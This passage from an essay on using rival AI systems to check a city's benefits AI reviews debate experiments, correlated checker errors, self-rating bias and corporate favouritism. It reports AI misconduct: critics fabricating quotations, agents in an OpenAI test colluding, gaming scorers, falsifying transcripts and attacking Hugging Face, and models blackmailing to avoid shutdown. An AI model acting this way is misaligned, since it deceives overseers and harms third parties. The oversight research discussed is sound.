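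Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, making up quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. The number of turns a debate needs therefore seems to depend on how easily the critic can fool the judge.

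In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with access to the true answers while the solver stayed fixed. Critics rewarded for sorting solutions into right and wrong learned to do it reasonably well, but those rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. An opponent can evidently reason well enough and still lack the ability to persuade, possibly because the judge is hard to sway or inconsistent.

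### Two experts who try to agree

If trying to win makes a critic behave worse, one could remove the contest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, paired models from different companies and kept only difficult questions on which the two disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and could change their minds after each turn. If two experts disagreed about a claimant's income, for example, the crux might be whether one payment in May was a wage or a back payment.

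The judges were two small models that answered 19.6 percent of the questions correctly on their own. They reached 49.2 percent with debate, 57.0 percent when each expert made its case without seeing the other's, and 62.1 percent with the cooperative version. With one of the two pairs of experts, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different ability. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with the cooperative version than with debate, but the stronger ones scored about three points lower.

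The experts in this experiment were clearly unequal, since on the disputed questions the better model of each pair was right about 65 percent of the time and the other about 35 percent. With debate, the judges did no better than if they had chosen between the two answers by coin toss. A judge who always believed the better model would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than even the cooperative version achieved, but the judges had no way of knowing which model was better, and citizens usually don't either. These averages include both disputes in which the weaker model was right and disputes in which it was wrong, so they don't show how often a weaker but honest opponent convinces the judges.

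The judge also has little to do in the cooperative version. The experts eventually agreed on at least 96 percent of the questions, and when they did, the judge almost always accepted their answer. Most of its wrong verdicts must therefore have come from questions where both experts agreed on the wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and follow their instructions. This may hold for two consultants whom a council hires to find out what happened. The assumption is much less safe for an agency defending its own decisions, because its AI may have no reason to concede, and an opposing AI that is willing to be persuaded would be easy to beat.

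### What differed between the two sides

"Equally strong" can mean equal in reasoning ability, computing power, access to records or persuasiveness. Most of the experiments varied the gap between the judge and the AI systems but kept the two opposing sides the same.

| Experiment | Difference between the opposing sides | Difference between them and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | None by design | Records |
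| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, main debates | None | Records |
| The same, tournament | Persuasion, which came partly from a better model and partly from extra computing | Records |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | None by design | Records in some tasks, reasoning ability in others |
| Engels and colleagues | None | Reasoning ability and, in some tasks, records |
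| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | None | Reasoning ability |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | None | Reasoning ability and knowledge |
| Kenton and colleagues | None in the main runs; a critic that stopped learning in the preliminary ones | Reasoning ability |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reasoning ability, which they did not vary step by step | Reasoning ability |

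None of these experiments gave the two sides different records. The training experiment came closest, because the critic couldn't see the solver's private reasoning, but both worked from the same problem. The experiments also didn't test an opponent with less computing power for finding flaws. In the tournament, some debaters had more computing power than others, but they used it to write more persuasive drafts.

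Those are the two kinds of strength that a claimants' association is most likely to lack, even if it rents the same model as the agency. Experimenters could use the same science-fiction stories to test the effect of missing records. They would give the dishonest debater the whole story and the honest one a tenth of it, then increase the honest debater's share until the judge's accuracy stopped improving.

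## When the checking AI comes from the provider being checked

A claimants' association that wants an AI as capable as the agency's can rent the same one. In the code and logic experiment, a second copy of the same AI helped the judge in three of five pairings. But the experimenters ran both copies and could compare every verdict with the right answer. In the city, the provider would run both copies, and nobody would have a set of right answers to compare the verdicts with.

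Suppose the provider offers the association a checking tool built on the agency's model. The tool may misread the back payments the same way the agency's AI did. It may also judge a decision leniently because the same model made it, or play down a mistake that would embarrass the provider. Even if the tool could find the flaw, the provider might not give it access to enough files. Switching to another company's AI helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

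### Checkers that miss the same flaws

Say the agency has made 1,000 wrong decisions, and the association's AI misses 100 of them. The association adds a second AI that also misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, the second AI misses 10 of the 100 that got past the first, so 1 percent of the flaws survive both checks. But AI models tend to have correlated errors, which means that different models are wrong on the same questions in the same way. If each checker misses a share m of the flaws, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

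m² + r × m × (1 − m).

The correlation r is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that miss exactly the same flaws. If each checker has a miss rate of m = 0.1 and r = 0.6, the chance that both miss a given wrong decision is 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.064. Out of 1,000 wrong decisions, both would miss 64, compared with 10 if they were independent.

A much weaker second checker, catching only 36 percent of flaws, would leave the same 64 if its misses were independent of the first checker's. An association that already has one good checker may therefore gain more from adding an AI that tends to miss different flaws than from adding an equally strong one.

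It is hard to find a checking AI that is different enough from the AI it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, while random picks among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks. The 60 percent is not a correlation of 0.6, because it leaves out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong. Some of the overlap probably arises because certain wrong answers would tempt anybody, but that doesn't help a claimant, because those are the kind of errors that two checkers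 will both miss.

Using a checker from a different company made surprisingly little difference. Models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies in the smaller set, and 6.6 points more often in the larger one. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement in the smaller set rising by about 5.5 points if one model of the pair was one standard deviation more accurate. Better checkers make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more often shared. Company names can also be misleading. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

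Correlated errors do a different kind of damage when an AI is the judge, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct and the right answer as wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade answers from 39 models without giving the graders the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family as right, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 percent right against 41. If the city used the agency's model as judge, an opponent that correctly pointed out a back payment could lose the argument because the judge made the same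 mistake as the agency.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions about events that had since been settled. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how many blind spots the models share, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. When something happens that every sensible forecaster thought unlikely, all of them miss in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. The models in both studies are also old by now.

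*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) handled this sort of problem better. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, some of them recent, on ten sets of questions, and adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. They also measured how similar each pair of models' writing was, using a file-compression program, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Among the pairs whose writing differed most, the excess of shared wrong answers over chance was 48 percent lower than among the most similar pairs, but still above zero.

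A city could use this method to choose a second checker, because it needs only samples of each model's writing and no access to the models' inner workings. But the link is modest, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether two models picked this way catch more errors together.

A different AI checker can also be worse at finding errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers. They had each AI model review the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. The table gives the percentage of planted errors each model caught.

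| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

An association that replaced GPT-5.5 with Gemini for the sake of independence would have caught less than a fifth as many errors with the one-sentence request, and a little over 60 percent as many with the long instructions. Adding Gemini as a second checker would have done no harm, but with the one-sentence request it would have done little good. Even if the two models' misses were independent, the share of astrophysics errors caught would have risen only from about 61 to 65 percent. With the long instructions, it would have risen from 61 to 76 percent. Good instructions cost far less than a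 better model, and an association can write them without anyone's permission. (An AI planted these errors, so the rates may be different for mistakes that arise naturally.)

### Rating a decision in the conversation that produced it

A model that can detect a flaw may still miss it in its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared how ten models rated code they had just written in the same conversation with how they rated the same code when a user pasted it into a new one. The models tended to rate the code as safer and more correct when it appeared as something they had just written.

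In one test, hidden comments in software files instructed the model to write insecure code. The bias made the model five times as likely to approve the resulting code. In another test, an AI assistant leaked confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help.

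The bias raised the ratings of bad work more than those of good work, which made the ratings less informative. When the model rated its own code in a new conversation, it rated working code above code that didn't work 99 percent of the time. When it wrote and rated the code in a single reply, that fell to 89 percent.

Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to cause the bias. The code had to appear in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and the bias was strongest when the model really had written it. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often test a checker on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. Such a test can make the checker look more reliable than it will be on its own work.

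The remedy takes almost no effort. The agency gets a better check from the same model if it sends the finished decision and the payslip to a new conversation than if it ends each case by asking the AI whether it is sure. An association outside the agency would start a new conversation anyway, so this bias mostly affects checks that the agency runs on itself. A new conversation does not fix shared blind spots, however. A model that treats every payment from an employer as a monthly wage will do the same in the next conversation.

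Some researchers worry that copies of a capable model could knowingly cover for one another. Khullar and colleagues think the bias they found is unlikely to have this cause, but the result would look much the same to someone relying on the check.

### Criticising the company that made the AI

A checker's bias matters if the provider might be at fault. The back-payment error could come from the agency's instructions to the model or from a misreading by the model. If the model caused it, the provider might owe the city money and have to warn its other customers. A checking tool biased towards its maker might attribute the error to the instructions.

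No study has tested that case directly, but there is evidence that some models have such a tilt. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They asked 21 models, three from each company, 25 kinds of question about the stories, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was.

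Finke and Casper estimated how much kinder a company's models were to that company than expected, given how those models treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. This accounts for some companies having worse scandals than others and some models being gentler about everyone. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that the models always defend their maker and always condemn everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no measurable favouritism.

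These effects are small for any single answer. xAI's tilt is about 0.6 of a point on the scorers' 1-to-5 scale, and OpenAI's is about 0.14. A councillor who asked the provider's tool a few questions would have no way of noticing the tilt. Finke and Casper needed a large statistical test to find it, and they don't know what causes it. A company might train its models to protect its reputation. The tilt might also be a by-product of something else, such as training on text that the company's employees wrote, or the models might have developed it on their own.

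For all four companies whose models showed a tilt, the newest model was the least partial. The problem may be fading, but newer models may also be better at detecting a test and adjusting their behaviour. At least 23 answers from two Claude models mentioned the possibility of a test.

Finke and Casper also found that the models that did the scoring didn't favour their own company. But nobody had told these models which company's AI had written each answer, so they had little basis for favouritism. The result is therefore weak evidence that a provider's tool would be fair when it knows whose work it is checking. So, as a precaution, the association could remove the names of the provider and its products from the material before submitting it.

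A second test also found little favouritism. In Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored the behaviour of 24 models in 904 scenarios that put them under pressure to lie, manipulate or break rules. Claude models took the top two places, but Petrova and Burden report that the scorer's bias towards Claude models was negligible. On a sample of 50 scenarios, Opus 4.5's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

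This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who found that graders significantly overrated some models from their own company. The results may differ because Petrova and Burden gave their graders written criteria for passing and failing each scenario, while the graders in Kim and colleagues' earlier study had only their own answers to compare with. If so, a city could make a provider's checking tool safer by writing the criteria itself, for instance that a payment counts as income only for the month in which the claimant earned it.

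In the same test, the AI and the human raters mostly agreed on the scores but rarely on which failings justified them. Their agreement on the failings was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This weakness matters more to councillors than to researchers. A critic has to give reasons that the judge can check, and a correct verdict with the wrong reasons could send a councillor to the wrong page of the file.

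### An investigation on the provider's premises

A fair and capable critic is still limited by what it is allowed to see. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much a provider can control that access, even when the provider is trying to help.

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible as set, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject the cheat, so they kept looking for ways to hide what they had done. About 700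 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as theirs, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

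The three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. That was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

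OpenAI thus supplied the evidence, the AI that checked it and the computing power to run that AI. METR estimates it used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for access to a model. OpenAI first capped METR's use at 40 million tokens a minute. After the investigators asked, it raised the cap to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, searching all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, as the investigators did, would have taken about 32 hours at the first limit and a little over three at the limit for the third visit, which lasted two days.

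OpenAI's safety filters also hindered the investigation, because they are meant to stop people from using the model for hacking and the investigation was about hacking. OpenAI switched them off, which METR calls crucial. The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't use it either.

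Wider access changed what the investigators found. On their first visit, they worked with about 80 transcripts and then another 200. To check how complete this set was, they picked random messages from the agents' message board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the activity. It then assembled a much larger set, whose agents had written well over 95 percent of the messages.

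The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts had passages that didn't match what the agent's commands had done. All the cases they found were small trials, but even an honest and careful report based on the second visit would have missed them.

The check on completeness would also work in the city. Councillors could pick callers at random from a helpline's log and see how many have a file at the agency. This could show how many people, like the woman whose application crashed, are missing from the agency's records.

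OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the similar message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

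In a footnote to the report, the investigators acknowledge they were aware that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and negotiating the text. They stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, which the record of widening access supports. But any critic that needs a company's invitation has a reason to keep that company willing to invite it again. A claimants' association, which has far less standing than METR, might not be invited at all.

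### What an independent model could have added

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to rely on it without checking it. They found that Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face and labelled the code as routine diagnostics. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy of Sol review the episode, and it answered that the first account may have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, since other agents had approved the plan. The AI auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* yielded in a similar way.

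METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out, because copies of Sol had knowingly taken part in the misconduct. There was also little sign that agents would report one another. Across all the transcripts, the search found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none did.

If the reviewer had come from another company, there would have been much less reason to suspect it of covering for its own copies, but it might have been just as lenient. Most of the agents were copies of the research model, so Sol usually sided with a model other than itself. Sol also read the transcripts as documents instead of rating its own work in the original conversation, so the remedy that worked for Khullar and colleagues was in effect already in place. Perhaps language models tend to accept the point of view of any long account they read, in which case another company's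 model would have done the same. Changing Sol's instructions helped somewhat.

An independent model would have been most useful for estimating how much Sol had missed. Sol's search found the 96 falsified transcripts, and the investigators know of cases it overlooked. Suppose a second model had searched the same transcripts and found 80, of which 64 were also on Sol's list. Sol would then have found 64 of the second model's 80, or 80 percent. If the two models' misses were independent, Sol's 96 would be about 80 percent of the true total, which would come to

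96 × 80 / 64 = 120.

If the models shared blind spots, their findings would overlap more than those of independent searchers, and the true total would be higher than 120. A second search with Sol itself would be the most misleading, because two copies might find nearly the same 96, making it look as if almost nothing was missing. Another company's model would probably give a better estimate that was still too low. An association could run the same calculation on the agency's files with only the two lists of suspected errors.

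An independent model would not have changed the dates under investigation, the redactions or the loss of access to the research model. OpenAI would also have had to send its agents' unredacted reasoning to a competitor's servers. The investigators could have avoided that by running an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on machines inside OpenAI's offices. But reading hundreds of millions of tokens a minute takes a lot of hardware, which OpenAI would probably have had to provide too.

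A city has one advantage over METR in that it can set terms before anything goes wrong. Its contract could require the provider to keep a working copy of every model version that decided cases, and to give outside checkers enough capacity to read all the files. It could also let them check those files with another company's AI, if that company is willing to have its model used against a competitor.

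## Whether rival AI companies would expose each other's errors

A rival AI company has the means to check the city's provider because it has its own model and the computing power to run it. It also has a motive, since it may win the agency's contract if the provider loses it. A claimants' association usually has a motive but not the means. Economists have studied since the 1980s whether opposed interests are enough to bring out the truth. They found that it depends on who holds the evidence, whether the judge can verify it, and what the two sides disagree about.

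### Two companies and one hidden fact

Suppose the council must either renew the provider's contract or give it to the provider's only rival. It wants to renew if the provider's model handles back payments correctly. Both companies know whether it does and hold test results that nobody could have forged. If the model misreads back payments, the rival publishes the results and wins the contract. If the model reads them correctly, the provider publishes the results and keeps the contract. The council only has to read the results it receives, and doesn't have to understand AI or suspect anyone.

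*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out when this reasoning holds and shows that a judge may not need the rival at all. Suppose the provider has measured its error rate on back payments, which could be anything from 1 to 10 percent, and the council knows this. A provider with a rate of 1 percent would publish it. Silence therefore means a rate of at least 2 percent, so a provider with 2 percent would publish too, and so on up the scale. The council can assume that a silent provider has a rate of 10 percent.

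This works only if the judge knows what the company could reveal and what it wants. A council that has never heard of the back-payment problem learns nothing from the provider's silence about it. Competition can make up for the judge's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that without such opposition, competition alone is generally not enough for a judge who is poorly informed or too trusting.

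The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives three conditions for adversarial litigation. The two sides must be equally well informed, both must have access to verifiable evidence of the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that even a naive judge would reach with all the facts. The first two conditions require parity in records rather than in reasoning ability.

### Companies that choose their own tests

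AI companies don't start out with all the facts. They decide what to test, and can choose tests that flatter their products. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) studied what happens when several parties choose their own tests and a judge sees all the results. They built on their earlier work about a single persuader, which shows how far a company can sway the judge when it has no rival.

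Suppose the council thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the provider's model reads back payments correctly, and will renew the contract if it becomes at least 50 percent sure. With a perfect test, the provider would keep the contract 40 percent of the time. It does better with a lenient test that a sound model always passes and a faulty one passes two thirds of the time. The chance of a pass is then

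0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8.

Half of that comes from sound models, so after a pass the council is exactly 50 percent sure the model is sound, and it renews. The council knows how lenient the test is and interprets the result correctly. Even so, it makes the right decision only 60 percent of the time, no better than if it had ignored the test and switched to the rival.

Suppose the rival can also test the provider's model. Gentzkow and Kamenica's argument depends on each party being able to add to what the others reveal but not take anything away. When the model passes the lenient test, the rival is about to lose the contract, so it gains from any further test that might lower the council's confidence. If the council is leaning towards rejecting the model but is still unsure, the provider has a reason to run another test. At least one of the companies therefore gains from more testing until the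 council knows for certain whether the model is sound.

The proof requires directly opposed interests and gains that are "sufficiently nonlinear" in what the judge believes. The second condition would fail if the council divided the 10,000 cases between the two companies in proportion to its confidence in each. A further test might raise or lower the provider's share, but on average it would leave the share unchanged, so neither company would have a reason to test anything. A contract that one company wins outright should therefore lead the companies to reveal more information than a shared contract would, although it leaves the city with a single provider.

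It also matters that the rival is allowed to test the provider's product as well as its own. In Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each competitor reveals information only about its own proposal. Competitors reveal more as their number grows, but they approach full disclosure only as that number approaches infinity. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a city that relies on what each company says about its own product should expect some information to be missing.

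There is some laboratory evidence that competition increases disclosure. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two persuaders who competed in turn and in public revealed more in total than a single persuader did. Such experiments assign the participants opposing interests, while a city has to find out whether its suppliers' interests conflict.

### Biases that cancel out

Even if no company's AI has aims that fully match citizens' interests, the companies' biases may cancel out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each owned by a drug company. Each model favours good treatment but also its owner's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, the average of the models' aims is good treatment alone, because one company's sale is another's loss.

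Their general condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. For two providers, that means

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + c ≈ u,

where U₁ and U₂ measure how much each provider likes an outcome, u measures how much the user likes it, the weights w₁ and w₂ are not negative, and c is any constant. The largest remaining gap is called ε. In one version, the user tries out all the providers and then picks the best one for every task. Collina and colleagues prove that the user then ends up at most about 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would have delivered. This holds in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no provider could gain by changing its own model alone.

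The condition breaks down when the providers want something in common. Let C stand for correct benefit decisions and b for whatever the city's provider gains at its rival's expense. Let s stand for what both gain when governments keep handing decisions to AI. An equal mix of their aims is

½(C + b + s) + ½(C − b + s) = C + s.

In this example, the effects of the providers' rivalry cancel out, but no choice of weights removes the effect of their shared interest in automation. Adding a third provider with the same interest wouldn't help. Adding a newspaper or a public-sector union might, because neither gains from automation.

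In Collina and colleagues' simulations, users usually did significantly better with two providers than with one. They also compared people's answers to opinion surveys with those of nine language models, and a weighted mix of the models matched individual people more closely than the best single model did. But they call their experiments simple and stylised, and their theory assumes that the user draws the best possible conclusions from the models' answers, which councillors may not do. Averaging also would not remove errors that models from different companies share.

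This theorem guarantees nothing for a city whose provider has no serious competitor. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies that case, in which a single misaligned party supplies the information.

### Why the rival might keep quiet

Suppose the provider's only rival supplies similar systems to 40 other cities, at $1 million a year each, and learns about the back-payment error. Exposing it would give the rival an even chance of taking over this city's contract, which is also worth $1 million a year. That is an expected gain of $500,000 a year. But a scandal would prompt the other cities to examine their own systems. If each then had a 5 percent chance of cancelling, the rival would expect to lose

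40 × 0.05 × $1 million = $2 million

a year. It would do better to say nothing. Its own model may well misread back payments too, which would make the scandal even more expensive.

In this case, a council that had all the facts might go back to human caseworkers, which neither company wants. The last of the conditions for litigation is therefore not met, however fiercely the two compete for customers. The council can still be sceptical. It can ask both companies for their error rates on back payments and treat a refusal as a bad sign, but only if somebody thinks to ask about back payments.

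Retaliation can have the same effect even when the flaw is the provider's alone. The provider could respond by looking for faults in the rival's systems elsewhere. If this created a 50% chance of the rival losing each of two of its 40 contracts, the rival's expected loss would be $1 million a year, twice what it stood to gain by exposing the flaw. The companies could stay silent without any agreement if each expected the other to retaliate, which is more likely when they compete in every city than when they rarely compete.

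A rival willing to expose errors may lack the evidence. It can test the provider's model on invented payslips, but it can't see the agency's instructions to that model or the claimants' files. If the error comes from an instruction to count every payment from an employer as income, the model will pass all the rival's tests. The council could give the rival the instructions and a set of anonymised cases, which the theory suggests would help more than finding a rival with a slightly better model.

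The evidence might also be false. A company can easily invent a transcript in which a competitor's model makes a mistake, and a company whose model did make the mistake can claim that the transcript was invented. If the council can't tell whether a transcript is real, the rival's objection is of little use. The council could check by submitting the same case to the provider's model several times, since a language model may answer differently each time. If the model misreads the payslip half the time, 20 attempts will almost certainly reveal the error. If it misreads the payslip 5 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 attempts will come out right and an honest rival will appear to have invented the transcript.

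*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* distinguishes between the cost of disclosing the truth and the cost of hiding or falsifying it. When disclosure is expensive, each party may leave it to the others, and under some conditions adding informants leaves the judge worse off. When concealment or falsification is expensive, one party's openness encourages the others to disclose too, and adding informants doesn't harm the judge in this way. A city that wants to use rivals against each other should therefore pay for the tests and fine companies for false statements.

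### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind and described its half in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarised what Anthropic found.

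| | OpenAI testing Anthropic | Anthropic testing OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, attempts to get around safeguards, made-up facts, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery of users, sabotage, self-preservation |
| Good results | Claude handled conflicting instructions best, and Sonnet 4 schemed about as rarely as o3 | o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models |
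| Bad results | Claude resisted attempts to get around its safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 percent of the questions in tests for made-up facts | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including drug synthesis |

Each company published findings that favoured its competitor, which counts against the suspicion that rivals will only smear each other. In one test, OpenAI corrected the result in Anthropic's favour after allowing for mistakes by its automatic grader, and found that Claude performed about as well as o3. A rival that reported the raw score to a council would have wrongly accused its competitor, perhaps unknowingly.

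The exercise also revealed a weakness of rivals as critics: a company that uses tests built for its own products will tend to look for those products' faults. For one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that its testers had developed by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, but OpenAI points out that Claude may have other vulnerabilities that those prompts don't reach. In the city, a rival might similarly run thousands of questions about rent and childcare but none about a back payment.

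OpenAI tested Claude through Anthropic's public API, the service outside developers use to access its models. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the results were published, so the criticisms of its models concerned the previous generation. The tests were deliberately artificial, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them. They are weak evidence of how often either company's AI gets an ordinary official decision wrong.

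That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. Techzine reported that both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the safety tests. Even so, the dispute shows that a provider can shut out a competitor by enforcing its terms. A council should check whether its provider's terms allow a rival to test the model before relying on such tests, and write the permission into its own contract if they don't. It should do the same with the rival's terms if it wants to use the rival's model as the critic.

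Companies also test competitors' models outside such exchanges. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated scenarios and named the models in the results. In one scenario, five popular models resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so most often, in 96 percent of runs. The finding that the problem isn't specific to Claude was convenient for Anthropic but also useful to the public, and Anthropic could not have made it by testing only its own models.

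Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Outsiders can use shared tools like this to repeat a company's test of its competitor instead of relying on the company's account. A claimants' association could also use the method with its own scenarios about payslips.

### Rivals that work together

In 2026 the companies discussed testing each other more and cooperating more closely. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that the two had been close to a new agreement. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported the same month that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that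 the three had been discussing a joint standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A standards body could make the companies better critics of one another. If they all ran the same tests and published in the same format, a council could compare the results, and false accusations would be easier to disprove. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI wrote that more standardised tests would make future rounds easier, and that AI labs should "hold each other accountable".

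But the companies would also decide together which tests count. If none of them wanted a test for errors in benefit decisions, the industry standard might leave it out, and each company could still truthfully tell a council that it met the standard. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics suspect the leading companies' proposals are partly meant to entrench them against smaller rivals. The article describes a Senate bill from July 2026 that would exempt AI labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats. That exemption is narrow, and sharing a warning about an attack is very different from agreeing to keep quiet about a customer's complaint. Still, companies that cooperate regularly can more easily learn what their competitors would rather keep private.

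Gentzkow and Kamenica find that the set of possible outcomes doesn't become less informative when parties stop colluding, when more parties join, or when the parties' interests become more opposed. Poor coordination among the parties can still sometimes leave the judge worse off. These results are a reason to watch closely whether AI companies gain joint control over testing, which would be a step towards collusion, and whether new competitors enter, which would be a step away from it.

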